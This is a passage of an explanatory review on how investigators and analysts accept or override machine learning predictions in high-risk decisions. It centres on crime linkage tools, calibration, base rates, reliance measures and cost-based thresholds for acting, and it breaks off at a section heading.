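# When experts accept a machine learning model's predictions in high-risk decisions

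## What it means for an expert to accept a prediction

Police forces, tax authorities, banks and child protection agencies use machine learning models to sort through more cases than their staff could read. These models are programs that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. A model's prediction about a case can be a score, a label, an alert or a place in a ranked list. In high-risk work, an expert such as an investigator, analyst or social worker usually looks at the prediction and decides what to do. She accepts the prediction when she acts on it or moves her own judgement towards it, and she overrides it when she decides against it after seeing it. Researchers study what leads experts to accept predictions, and whether they accept the right ones.

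### From case records to a ranked list

The Serious Crime Analysis Section, a unit of the UK's National Crime Agency, looks for sexual offences against strangers that the same person may have committed. Its database holds around 37,000 cases. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how an analyst there works. She starts from one offence, called the index offence, and lists the behaviours that the offender seems likely to repeat. Then she searches the database for other offences with those behaviours. Even a close match is weak evidence of a link if many offenders behave the same way. The method assumes that offenders act consistently from one crime to the next and differ enough from each other for that consistency to be useful.

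A model can do the first search. The unit's analysts have tried a tool that compares the index offence with the others and ranks them by how likely it is that the same person committed both, giving each a score between 0 and 1. The tool bases the score on five features, the pieces of information that a model takes as input, including the similarity of the offender's methods and the distance between the two scenes.

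Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network*, built a research model on the same unit's records, and it shows how a score of this kind can come about. They turned each offence into 446 yes-or-no features, such as whether the offender used a weapon. A 1 means that someone observed the thing and recorded it. A 0 means either that it did not happen or that nobody wrote it down, and about 91% of the entries are 0. A neural network then compresses each offence into eight numbers. During training, on offences whose offenders are known, the network learns to place two crimes by the same person close together and crimes by different people far apart. To compare two new offences, the program measures the distance D between their sets of eight numbers and converts it into a score:

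score = exp(−D / β), with β about 3.3

A distance of zero gives a score of 1, a distance of 3.3 gives about 0.37, and very distant pairs score close to 0.

The eight numbers have no names, so an analyst cannot tell from them why two offences scored 0.8. The model's interpretability, the extent to which a person can understand why it gave a prediction, is therefore low. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with a fixed weight for each, is much easier to follow. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (Judd et al., 2025) describes it as the standard method in the field and mentions its simplicity and interpretability as advantages for police. Designers can also attach an explanation to a prediction, which is information that shows what the prediction is based on, such as coloured cells for the weight of each feature.

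A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance only if the model is calibrated, so that about 70% of the pairs scoring near 0.7 turn out to be linked. The formula above doesn't guarantee this, since it converts any distance into a number between 0 and 1. The main measure that Zhan and colleagues report, the area under the curve (AUC), depends only on the order of the pairs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked one, and their best version reached 84%. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but would make a calibrated model uncalibrated.

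The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing being looked for is present. Zhan and colleagues tested their model on 1,165 solved offences from 2021 to 2025, later than those it was trained on. These offences form 678,030 possible pairs, of which 68 were truly linked, or about one in 10,000. One version of the model found 29 of the 68 linked pairs and missed 39 (false negatives). It also flagged 97,013 pairs that were not linked (false positives). A flagged pair therefore had roughly a one in 3,300 chance of being a real link, about three times the chance for a pair drawn at random. Another version found 53 of the 68 but produced more false positives.

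Zhan and colleagues reasonably defend the model as a screen that removes most of the material before anyone has to read it. When the target is rare, a model can be worth using even if most of the cases it flags are false alarms. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives a less extreme example. If 5% of homes contain lead hazards and 30% of the homes a model picks have them, inspectors who use the model will find nothing on seven visits out of ten, but they will still find six times as many hazards per visit as inspectors who choose homes at random.

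An analyst reads only the top of the list of 97,000 pairs, which in the trial of the unit's tool meant the top 20. She needs to know how many of those are right, and she cannot work that out from a respectable AUC over the whole database. Amarasinghe and colleagues likewise argue that public agencies with a fixed number of inspectors or counsellors should choose a model for its precision among the cases their staff can handle.

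The analyst now picks a high-ranked offence, notes its reference number, opens the file in another database and compares the two crimes behaviour by behaviour. If she decides they may be linked, she has a lead, which justifies further inquiry but does not by itself justify action against a person.

### Adoption, trust and acceptance

Studies often say loosely that a unit "accepts" a tool, but the word can cover four things that do not always occur together in practice.

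An organisation adopts a tool when it buys or builds it and makes it available to staff, but staff may not use it. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) cites a review of decision support systems in clinics in which practitioners used the system, on average, in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish the trust of senior decision-makers, which leads to a model's adoption, from the trust of the person who must act on a single prediction. A model's good overall record may persuade a police chief, but an analyst must decide whether to accept its prediction about a particular offence, which could be wrong even if the overall record is good.

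Acceptance is what an expert does with a particular prediction, which may not match her attitude toward the model. She may distrust the model and still act on its prediction because the case file supports it, or she may like the model and repeatedly override it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's predictions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Experts can adopt a model, trust it and accept most of its predictions, and still make bad decisions. Adoption, trust and acceptance rates are also much easier to measure than appropriate reliance, because measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing the right answers.

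### Follow, reject or cross-check

An expert can follow a model's recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) sets out these three responses, drawing on research at the Netherlands Police Lab for Artificial Intelligence, and describes appropriate reliance as avoiding both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance. A well-designed explanation gives an officer reasons to weigh when choosing among these responses. But in the paper's contextual model, characteristics of the person, the task and the organisation also affect whether the officer relies on the recommendation appropriately. An explanation that helps in one office may therefore do little in another where the queue is longer or the officers are less experienced.

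Cross-checking is the best response to a lead, and the analysts whom Woodhams and colleagues observed did a lot of it. It takes time and requires evidence that the model has not already used. If an analyst checks a high score by confirming that the two crimes happened near each other, but distance was one of the features behind the score, she has counted the same fact twice and learned almost nothing. She could properly check the score by reading the victim's account for a detail that the yes-or-no features left out.

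Cross-checking also makes acceptance harder to study. If one analyst follows a prediction immediately and another follows it after spending an hour checking it against the files, a log of final decisions will have the same entry for both.

### Counting acceptance

Researchers commonly use three measures. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the expert's final decision matches the prediction. It includes the cases where she would have reached the same answer alone, so it can be high even if she never looks at the screen. The switch rate leaves those out: of the cases in which her first judgement differed from the prediction, it is the share in which she changed to the model's answer. Where the judgement is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

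weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst first estimates a 20% chance of a link, sees the model's estimate of 60%, and settles on 30%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the model's. The measure is undefined if the two estimates were equal to begin with.

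All three measures can rise while decisions get worse. For example, if one in five pairs like this one turns out to be linked, the analyst's first estimate of 20% was right. Moving to 50% would raise the weight of advice from 0.25 to 0.75 and move her estimate further from the true rate.

A hypothetical example illustrates the agreement rate and the switch rate. An analyst judges whether each of 200 pairs of offences is linked. She and the model agree on 100 pairs and disagree on the other 100. Of the disputed pairs, 50 have full records, and the model is right on 45 of these. The other 50 have sparse records, and the model is right on only 15. Within each group, she can't tell which predictions are correct. After a training day that urges staff to trust the model, she accepts its predictions more often, and the entire increase is in pairs with sparse records.

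| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model, full records | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Follows the model, thin records | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Switch rate | 50% | 70% |
| Agreement rate, all 200 pairs | 75% | 85% |
| Disputes she can expect to get right | 68 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

A manager who watched only the two rates would call the training a success.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure reliance and criticizes the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the prediction turned out to be correct. That definition counts a sensible choice as a mistake if it turns out badly. It also ignores that following a model slightly less likely to be right than oneself is a smaller mistake than following one much less likely to be right. The definition also leads to contradictions.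 People using a model often do better than they would alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong predictions, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

The framework starts with the reliance level, the probability that the decision-maker follows the model's recommendation when it differs from her own. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the switch rate. The framework then compares her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations, and who knows how likely each is to be right. Four quantities follow, with numbers from the example of the invented analyst.

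The baseline is the score from always following the better of the two recommenders. Always following the model gets 60 disputes right and always following the analyst gets 40, so the baseline is 60. The benchmark is the best score anyone could expect from the available information. Here that means following the model on full records and the analyst on thin ones, which gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, so combining the two could add 20 to the baseline. The third quantity is the best score possible for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the analyst does. At her later rate of 70%, that person would follow it on all 50 full records and 20 of the thin ones, and get 72 right. The fourth is the analyst's own score, 60.

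Reliance loss is the part of the gap that she loses by following the model too often or too rarely, which is (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4. Discrimination loss is the part that she loses by following it in the wrong cases, which is (72 − 60) / 20 = 0.6. Before the training day, her reliance loss was zero, because 50% was the ideal rate, and her discrimination loss was already 0.6. Trusting the model more did not help with her real difficulty, which was telling good predictions from bad ones, and it added the reliance loss of 0.4.

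Real experiments can show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed data from three such studies. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had given online participants questions from a law school admission test, along with a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the model too often, but that this caused very little of their loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. Warning people to trust the model less would therefore have made almost no difference, and they needed help spotting the questions on which it was likely to fail.

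The other two reanalyses gave less clear-cut results. In Lai and Tan's (2019) experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement. Such an experiment can hardly show that people and models do better together. In Fogliato and colleagues' (2021) study of re-arrest forecasts, participants who made their own forecast before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

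None of these experiments tested investigators on their own cases. The benchmark is also an estimate, which Guo and colleagues computed by treating the available data as the whole truth. This overstates what anyone could achieve, though their conclusions held when they repeated the work with a more cautious method. The framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover an analyst who revises an estimate from 20% to 30%. It also requires a record of the expert's first judgement and the correct answer in each case, which a laboratory can supply, but a crime unit often has neither.

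### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had participants fly a simulated aircraft with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its recommendations even when valid instruments contradicted them. Explanations may also encourage automation bias. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025) warn that users may rely blindly on an output simply because it came with an explanation.

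Algorithm aversion means rejecting a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015. After their participants saw an algorithm and a human forecaster both make mistakes, they lost confidence in the algorithm faster, and many then preferred the human, who had done worse. Meyer notes that people do not always react this way, citing Logg, Minson and Moore, who found in 2019 that people preferred algorithmic judgement.

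The rate at which an expert accepts predictions does not show whether she trusts the model too little or too much. An analyst who overrides nine predictions in ten shows aversion if most of the overridden predictions were better than her own judgement, and competence if they were not. An expert can also be right to act on a prediction that is probably false. For example, an inspector may be right to visit a home with a 30% chance of a lead hazard, because the probability that justifies a visit depends on how bad it is to miss a hazard compared with making an unnecessary visit.

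### What sets investigative work apart

The targets are rare, as with the 68 links among 678,030 pairs, so most flags are false even when the model is useful. An investigator who checks flags carefully will spend much of her time finding nothing, which makes it hard to learn when to believe the model.

The evidence is incomplete. In Zhan and colleagues' data, a behaviour that went unrecorded looks the same as one that did not occur. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a related problem in its account of a project to extend crime linkage to neighbourhood crime. The College says that earlier research relied on hand-curated datasets and that real police data are often poor. A model's published accuracy may therefore be higher than its accuracy in practice.

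Analysts learn late, or never, whether a link the model predicted is real. Of the 22,282 offences in Zhan and colleagues' main dataset, more than 9,600 were unsolved. If the model links two unsolved crimes and nobody ever identifies an offender, the analyst can't tell whether the link was false or the police failed to prove a true one. The solved cases are also not a random sample. Most of the series used for training were identified through DNA or court results, and Zhan and colleagues caution that offenders in unsolved cases may behave differently.

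Mistakes in these decisions harm people. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that a woman had spent five months in jail after facial recognition software linked her to a bank fraud. Police had treated a lead as proof. False negatives also do harm, though it is harder to see. If nobody connects an offender's crimes, the offender may commit another.

Several conditions could determine whether an expert acts on a prediction in a high-risk decision, and whether she is right to. How sure she needs to be depends on the harm a false alarm or a miss would do. Interpretability may help her see why the model gave its answer. Evaluability is how well she can check whether the answer is correct, or whether the model is usually correct. Her own judgement may agree or conflict with the prediction, and her workload may leave no time to check it. Someone, perhaps the expert herself, will have to answer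 for the decision.

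## What crime analysts asked of a prediction tool and how they used it

To learn what makes experts act on predictions, researchers at a group of British universities have interviewed law enforcement staff and observed them using a model. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with investigators about a tool that was still to be developed. Woodhams and colleagues observed analysts at the Serious Crime Analysis Section as they used the crime linkage tool on real cases. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, but the participants came from different teams. Any mismatch between what the investigators wanted and what the analysts did may simply be because they are different people with different jobs.

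### What the investigators wanted

Nowack and colleagues interviewed twelve criminal investigators at an unnamed UK agency. The investigators came from three teams that had different tasks but dealt with the same type of crime, which is also confidential. The agency did not allow recordings, so one researcher asked questions while another took notes. Two researchers then separately listed every requirement they found in the notes. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was between 0.42 and 0.52 for the first three interviews and between 0.62 and 0.86 for the rest. After removing duplicates and requests outside the project's scope, they had 827 requirements.

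That number is less impressive than it sounds because it counts items in the notes rather than people who wanted them. The paper rarely gives the number of investigators who held a particular view. For confidentiality reasons, the team could not publish the functional requirements, which describe what the tool should do. The published results cover the qualities the tool would need before staff adopted it: scalability, accuracy, justification, trustworthiness and adaptability.

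Scalability here means keeping up with the data. New material arrives every day, in a volume one investigator called enormous, and an investigation sometimes can't continue until somebody makes a decision, so speed was a big concern. But one investigator would rather have waited longer for a more accurate result, and the researchers ranked accuracy above speed based largely on that interview.

The same investigator defined accuracy as understanding context the way a human can. A model can score well on a test by ranking most cases correctly and still misread a remark that any experienced investigator would understand. Another participant expected AI to lose certain kinds of information and wanted a person to assess it.

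To justify each prediction, the investigators asked for a short report, though they seem to have wanted it for different purposes. One wanted enough context to understand the decision fully. Another would have been satisfied with a statement of what the tool had found and a few key elements to review. The second request is more modest and arguably more useful, since the report would direct the investigator to evidence she can check.

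Trust in the tool depended partly on these reports and partly on experience. One investigator said he would have to use the tool himself before he trusted it. He thought a confidence score might help, and he wanted the tool to flag uncertain predictions. Nowack and colleagues suggest giving the score either as a number or in the standard phrases of UK intelligence assessments, which range from "remote chance" to "almost certain". They argue that low scores are as useful as high ones because they alert the investigator to look at other sources. This is true only if the scores are calibrated, because an investigator gets no warning about a wrong prediction with a high score.

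The last quality, adaptability, came up because offenders change their tactics and governments change their priorities. One investigator wanted the tool to use new kinds of information as they emerged, though not week by week. This conflicts with the previous quality, because an investigator who has learned from experience when to believe a tool may have to learn again after an update.

Two of the investigators also offered to explain their corrections so that the tool could learn from them. Giving such feedback may reduce users' trust, however. In an experiment that the paper cites, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had only some users give feedback to a model. Those users trusted the model less and thought it less accurate than the others did, whether or not its accuracy had changed, probably because correcting a model makes its mistakes harder to forget.

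The investigators also complained about the tools they already had. One said that an existing tool identified things correctly but produced many false positives, and that no automated tool they had seen was as effective as manual interpretation. For the later prototype, the developers trained several models for each kind of activity so that the system would not miss it. If the system flags an activity whenever any one model does, it will have fewer false negatives but more of the false positives that the investigator complained about.

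These interviews are good evidence that, in 2025 or earlier, these investigators wanted to keep the final decision. Nowack and colleagues also conclude from them that decision-making in law enforcement is very unlikely ever to become fully automatic. The interviews can't support that conclusion, because the investigators couldn't know what later software would be able to do.

### Attitudes in other police forces

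When the researchers asked which quality mattered most, two of the investigators named ease of use rather than accuracy. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar preference about explanations among Dutch police employees who used a text classifier, a model that sorts documents into categories. These employees cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether they could interpret or understand the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that users often misunderstand explanations that are too technical or abstract.

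This is consistent with the British investigators' wish for justification, because a person can want a reason that helps her proceed with a case without wanting to know how the model works. What people want may also depend on their work, since Zocholl and colleagues argue that different uses of AI in policing, and different groups of people, need very different explanations.

Broader surveys of police opinion are less useful for predicting what an officer will do. Dempsey, Brunet and Dubljević (2023), in *Exploring and Understanding Law Enforcement's Relationship with Technology*, interviewed 20 officers in North Carolina between November 2021 and March 2022. Ten had a positive view of AI, eight were ambivalent and two were negative. But the interviewer had to prompt five officers with examples of what AI meant, so some answers may be reactions to those examples. The researchers recruited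 officers through university leadership courses and participants' own contacts, and 17 of the 20 had at least ten years' service. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed considerably since.

The officers' views varied by technology. Only six were positive about self-driving cars. Gunshot detection uses microphones to alert police to shootings. Three officers thought it improved response times and saved lives, while another three thought it had no effect on crime, cost too much or did not work in rural areas. A police chief who knows an officer's opinion of "AI" therefore knows little about whether that officer will accept an alert from a particular system, and even less about whether the officer will accept the right alerts.

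### Six analysts and a list of twenty offences

Woodhams and colleagues evaluated LATIS, a crime linkage tool that came out of a long collaboration with the National Crime Agency. They believe theirs is the first evaluation of such a tool with working analysts and real crime series. In early focus groups, analysts from the agency had asked for automated support, a clear view of how the tool reached its predictions, and responsibility for the final decision.

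For each index offence, the screen in the study showed the 20 offences the model ranked highest. Each row gave a reference number, the probability score with a bar beside it, and a coloured cell for each of the five features. The features were the similarity of the offender's methods, the distance between the scenes, the time between the offences, and the differences in time of day and in the victims' ages. A stronger colour meant the feature contributed more to the score.

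Analysts could also open a behavioural matrix, a grid with a row for each offence and a column for each recorded behaviour. It often had several dozen columns and sometimes more than a hundred. A coloured cell meant that the behaviour was present. Analysts had long made such grids by hand, and the tool filled them in automatically.

Three analysts and three senior analysts volunteered. They worked on a different crime series in each session, and everyone took the series in the same order. Four people completed three sessions and two completed only the first two, for a total of 16 sessions. Sessions usually lasted 75 to 120 minutes. Two researchers watched and took notes, an eye tracker recorded where the analyst looked on the tool's screen, and the software logged each use of the matrix. Participants could consult the unit's other databases as usual.

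The researchers chose only series in which at least one truly linked offence appeared in the tool's top 20. They didn't tell the analysts or the colleagues running the sessions, because an analyst wouldn't know this in real work. This selection meant that there was always a true link to find in the top 20. At work, an analyst may start from an offence that has no link in the database, or one whose links the model has ranked far down the list.

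The developers' published claim about accuracy does not show how often this would happen. University of Leicester's *Tackling prolific offenders through crime linkage*, a policy brief by members of the same collaboration, reports that 95 of the algorithm's top 100 pairs overall were real links. But an analyst works from one particular offence, and its 20 best matches may be much weaker than those pairs. If a list in the study contained only the one real link that the researchers required, 19 of its 20 matches were wrong.

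Real cases may also be harder than research cases. *Linking serial sexual offences*, by Woodhams, Tonkin and others (2019), used 3,364 sexual offences from five countries to test how well behaviour separates linked from unlinked crimes. The AUC was 86% on the main sample but 79% for unsolved series that only DNA had linked. Analysts also work on unsolved offences, so they have good reason to look beyond the score.

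### Where the analysts looked

The analysts looked most often at the reference number, which they used to look up the offence in another database. So they were treating the list mainly as a guide to which files to read, as the researchers had hoped.

Distance and similarity of method got the next most attention. (The paper puts distance slightly ahead across all sessions combined but similarity ahead in each individual session, and both can't be right.) The other three features got much less. Analysts stopped looking at the probability scores partway down the list but kept looking at distance and similarity of method in the lower rows.

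Woodhams and colleagues take this as a sign that the display fits how analysts set priorities. It may well do so, since both features are familiar from years of casework, and an analyst who reads them after she has stopped reading the scores seems to be forming her own view. But the same two features also contributed most to the model's scores, and the tool shows bigger contributions in stronger colours. One participant said that the colours drew attention to key information. The display may therefore have drawn the analysts' eyes to what the model weighted most, whatever their own priorities were. Eye tracking also can't show whether analysts believed, doubted or even understood the coloured cells they looked at.

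The device also missed the most important part of the work because it covered only the tool's own screen. When an analyst turned to another database, it did not record what she read there or how long she spent on it.

### Checking with the behavioural matrix

The log of matrix use is the study's best evidence that analysts checked the model's suggestions. They opened the matrix 279 times in total, and at least ten times in each of 12 of the 16 sessions. They compared the index offence with a single other offence 260 of those times. Analysts evidently prefer to consider candidates one at a time, even though the tool lets them compare several at once.

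It is hard to tell how much checking the analysts did from either the number of selections or the time the matrix was open. One analyst opened the matrix 38 times in the first session and selected an average of 1.5 offences each time. That is 57 selections from a list of 20, so the analyst must have gone back to some offences repeatedly. The same analyst had the matrix open for 129 minutes in that session, longer than most whole sessions lasted. The window probably stayed open while the analyst was reading something else.

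The researchers report that participants kept the matrix open for an average of 2.52 minutes in session 1, 1.67 in session 2 and 1.59 in session 3. They attribute the decline partly to the first offence, which had more behaviours to compare, and partly to the analysts' growing familiarity with the tool. The analysts may also have been checking the tool less. If people hardly checked it at all after several weeks of use, it would be much riskier than this study suggests.

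The figures for individual analysts, however, don't show a steady decline. The reported averages are minutes per opening, not per participant. Two analysts, including the one with 129 minutes, missed session 3, and their absence alone lowered the last average. The table recalculates the averages, first for everyone and then for the four analysts who completed all three sessions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
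|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts taking part | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Number of openings | 109 | 98 | 72 |
| Minutes per opening | 2.52 | 1.67 | 1.59 |
| Minutes per analyst | 46 | 27 | 29 |
| Minutes per opening, same four analysts | 2.25 | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| Minutes per analyst, same four analysts | 35 | 21 | 29 |

Overall, the same four analysts spent less time with the matrix in session 2 than in session 1, then more again in session 3. Growing familiarity can't explain the rise. One analyst accounted for most of the earlier drop, having kept the matrix open for 47 minutes in session 1 but opened it only once in each later session, for less than 20 seconds. This analyst may have decided that the case files were more informative, or may have stopped checking; the log doesn't show which. Of the other three, one spent more time with the matrix in session 2 than in session 1, one spent less, and one spent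 about the same.

The analysts differed from each other much more than the sessions did. Two of the six accounted for 77% of the time the matrix was open. An average over the six describes none of them very well, and six other volunteers could easily have produced a different trend.

The matrix may be only a partly independent check on the AI predictions. Woodhams and colleagues call it independent, and no model decides what goes in it, but one of the model's five features is similarity of method, which presumably comes from the same records of behaviour. If so, a row of matching cells adds little evidence to a high similarity score. The matrix does show the analyst which behaviours match, so the analyst can judge whether they are unusual or common to hundreds of offences.

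### The ratings and a faulty chart

After each session, the participants filled in parts of three standard questionnaires about software. Their opinions were favourable overall. They rated ease of use and ease of learning highest, and disagreed much more about whether the tool made them more productive. Ratings on the main usability questionnaire rose with each session, which the researchers again attribute to familiarity, but the last average here also comes from only four people, and the hardest case came first.

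The analysts knew that their own agency had helped to develop the tool, and researchers were in the room while they used it. Two of the paper's authors work for the agency. The analysts may well have rated the tool generously out of politeness, so their mixed ratings for usefulness are more believable than their favorable ratings for ease of use.

Most of the written and spoken comments came from one person each. One analyst liked seeing the features side by side instead of searching for each separately, and another wanted to mark offences they had already considered. Three asked to be able to hide matrix columns that did not interest them. This would make a grid of a hundred columns easier to read, but analysts who hide behaviours they think are irrelevant might also hide a mismatch that should change their minds. One participant asked to remove irrelevant features from the ranked list,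 but those features would still influence the score unless the developers also retrained the model without them.

One analyst suggested grouping related behaviours under themes, but experts may not agree on the groups. When Zhan and colleagues worked with specialists to merge the database's 446 features into broader ones, an agency analyst with more than 20 years' experience ended up with 282, while forensic psychologists working from the research literature ended up with 217.

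The tool also had a radar plot, a chart with a spoke for each of the five features, for comparing selected offences with the index offence. The chart accidentally showed wrong data during the study. Participants pointed out the error, and the researchers discarded all the results about the chart.

So at least some of the analysts did not simply trust what was on the screen, though it is uncertain how far this extends to the model's predictions. An analyst can look up facts that show a distance or age difference is wrong, but nothing on the screen contradicts a wrong link score, so she may never learn of the error. The paper does not report how many participants noticed the fault or how long it took them. The fault may also have affected everything else the researchers measured. People who find one error in a tool have reason to check the rest more carefully, so some of the cross-checking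 in this study could have been a reaction to the broken chart.

### Stated wishes and observed conduct

The analysts had asked to remain the final decision-makers, and they behaved accordingly. All of them used the tool throughout and moved freely between it and their usual sources, which Woodhams and colleagues describe as partial trust. But the study reports no acceptance rate, so we can't tell how often the analysts' conclusions agreed with the model's ranking. An analyst who always accepted the top offence after checking it would leave much the same record as one who always rejected it. The analysts might also have checked the model's results out of professional habit or because they were being observed, rather than because of any view about the model.

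The study also doesn't report whether the analysts got the answers right, although accuracy was one of the qualities investigators had asked for in the interviews. Unlike in most field studies, the researchers knew of at least one real link in every list. They could have asked each analyst which offences she thought were linked, before and after she saw the scores, and counted how many analysts found the known link. Some of the other choices might have remained unresolved, but even a partial count would have been the first evidence on whether the tool improves decisions.

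Both groups had hoped for less manual work and less exposure to distressing material. The study didn't compare the tool with the old method, so it can't show whether the tool saved time. The analysts' observed behaviour gives some reason to doubt it, because if they still open file after file to check the model's suggestions, they are still reading the material the tool was supposed to spare them. To save time, they would have to open fewer files, which depends on how many of the top 20 offences are worth reading. The mixed productivity ratings suggest that some analysts weren't convinced the tool made them more productive.

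Analysts wanted a tool that shows when its predictions are uncertain, but the sessions did not test this. A ranked list always puts some offence first, even if none of the offences on it is connected to the index offence. Low scores could warn the analyst of this if the scores were calibrated and she paid attention to them. But every list in this study contained a real link, so it is not yet known how these analysts would respond to twenty wrong suggestions.

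## How the costs of error set the bar for acting

Whether a low score should stop an analyst depends on what she would do with the prediction. Opening a file on an unconnected offence wastes an hour of her time, but if an officer arrests the wrong person, that person may lose a job or spend months in jail. Decision theory offers a rule for how probable something must be to justify acting on it, given the harm each kind of error would do.

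### A bar for each action

Let p be the probability that the prediction is true, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting does harm only if the prediction is false, and holding back does harm only if it is true. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which tests whether language models act in line with their own stated beliefs, gives the expected costs as:

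expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of holding back = p × C_FN

Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second. Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

act if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Each cost here is how much worse an error is than the best action in the same situation, so the cost of missing an offender already includes the lost benefit of catching one.

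The bar for acting depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is r times as costly as a false alarm, the bar is 1 / (1 + r). Equal costs put it at 50%, the standard cut-off in classification, and *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) proves that this cut-off is wrong for any other ratio. The bar falls to a third in that paper's example of screening for osteoarthritis, where a miss is twice as costly as a false alarm, and to a quarter in an example from *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), where a miss is three times as costly.

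Suppose a calibrated model gives a 0.30 probability that a man committed an offence. One investigator is deciding whether to open an inquiry, and another is deciding whether to arrest him. The costs in the table are invented.

| | Opening an inquiry | Making an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false positive | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of a false negative | 20 | 5 |
| Bar | 1/21, about 5% | 50/55, about 91% |
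| Expected cost of acting at 0.30 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Expected cost of holding back at 0.30 | 6 | 1.5 |

The same prediction is easily good enough to justify opening an inquiry but falls far short of justifying an arrest. Wrongly deciding against an arrest does less harm than wrongly deciding against an inquiry, because the investigator can keep investigating without an arrest, whereas the case may end if nobody opens an inquiry. An arrest also needs legal grounds, which can't be established by weighing the harms of each error.

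The rule doesn't set the costs, and people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges' pretrial decisions with those a risk score alone would have produced. The score alone did worse on false positives. For predicting who would fail to appear in court, the analysis favours the judges if a false positive is at least 1.63 times as costly as a false negative. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally costly has no such clear reason to prefer the judges.

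### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose that one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a model flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest transactions. In 100,000 transactions, the model flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 honest transactions, so only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are real frauds.

About one alert in twelve is real, which is still above the 5% bar for an inquiry. If a needless check costs 1 and a missed case costs 20, checking every alert costs 999 in needless checks, while ignoring every alert costs 1,800 in missed cases. An investigator should therefore check them all.

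If only one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, the same model produces about 1,009 alerts, 9 of them for actual fraud. Checking them all wastes 1,000 and ignoring them costs 180, so the investigator would be right to override every one. The developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to below 0.18% to make checking worthwhile again.

Crime linkage is a more extreme case. Only about one in 3,300 of the pairs that Zhan and colleagues' model flagged was a real link, so opening the files for every flagged pair would make sense only if missing a link were about 3,300 times as bad as checking a pair. The ratio can be less extreme for an analyst who checks only the top-ranked pairs, provided those pairs are much more likely to be real links.

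Experts who see mostly false alarms tend to stop responding. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, cite a review in which physicians overrode at least 90% of alerts from decision support systems. Many of the overrides seemed to come more from overload than from clinical reasoning, though some of those may still have been right.

But someone could learn to ignore alerts that are worth checking. In the first fraud example, an investigator has about a one in three chance of finding no fraud in her next 12 alerts, and about a one in nine chance in her next 25. If she dismissed every alert unread, she would be right 92% of the time. She also notices each hour she loses on a false alarm, but she may never hear about a fraud she missed. Once she stops opening alerts, she no longer finds the real ones that might change her mind.

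A calibrated score can help by separating the alerts that are likely to be fraud from those that aren't. Suppose that 200 of the 1,089 alerts have a 40% probability of fraud and the other 889 have a probability of about 1%. The first group contains 80 frauds and the second contains 10. An investigator who checks only the first group wastes 120 on false alarms and loses 200 through missed frauds, for a total cost of 320, compared with 999 for checking every alert. She couldn't do this without the scores, because all 1,089 alerts would look the same.

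Whoever sets the cut-off for an alert is deciding how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case, even if they don't realise it. A cut-off that suits inquiries is far too low for arrests. If the model gives a score instead of just an alert, people considering different actions can each apply their own cut-off.

Experts who compare a model's score with the bar for acting will make mistakes if the score is badly calibrated. In the osteoarthritis example, an over-confident model gives a probability of 23% when the true probability is 40%. Because 23% is below the one-third bar, the doctor doesn't act when she should.

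### Misses in interactive tools, false alarms in automated ones

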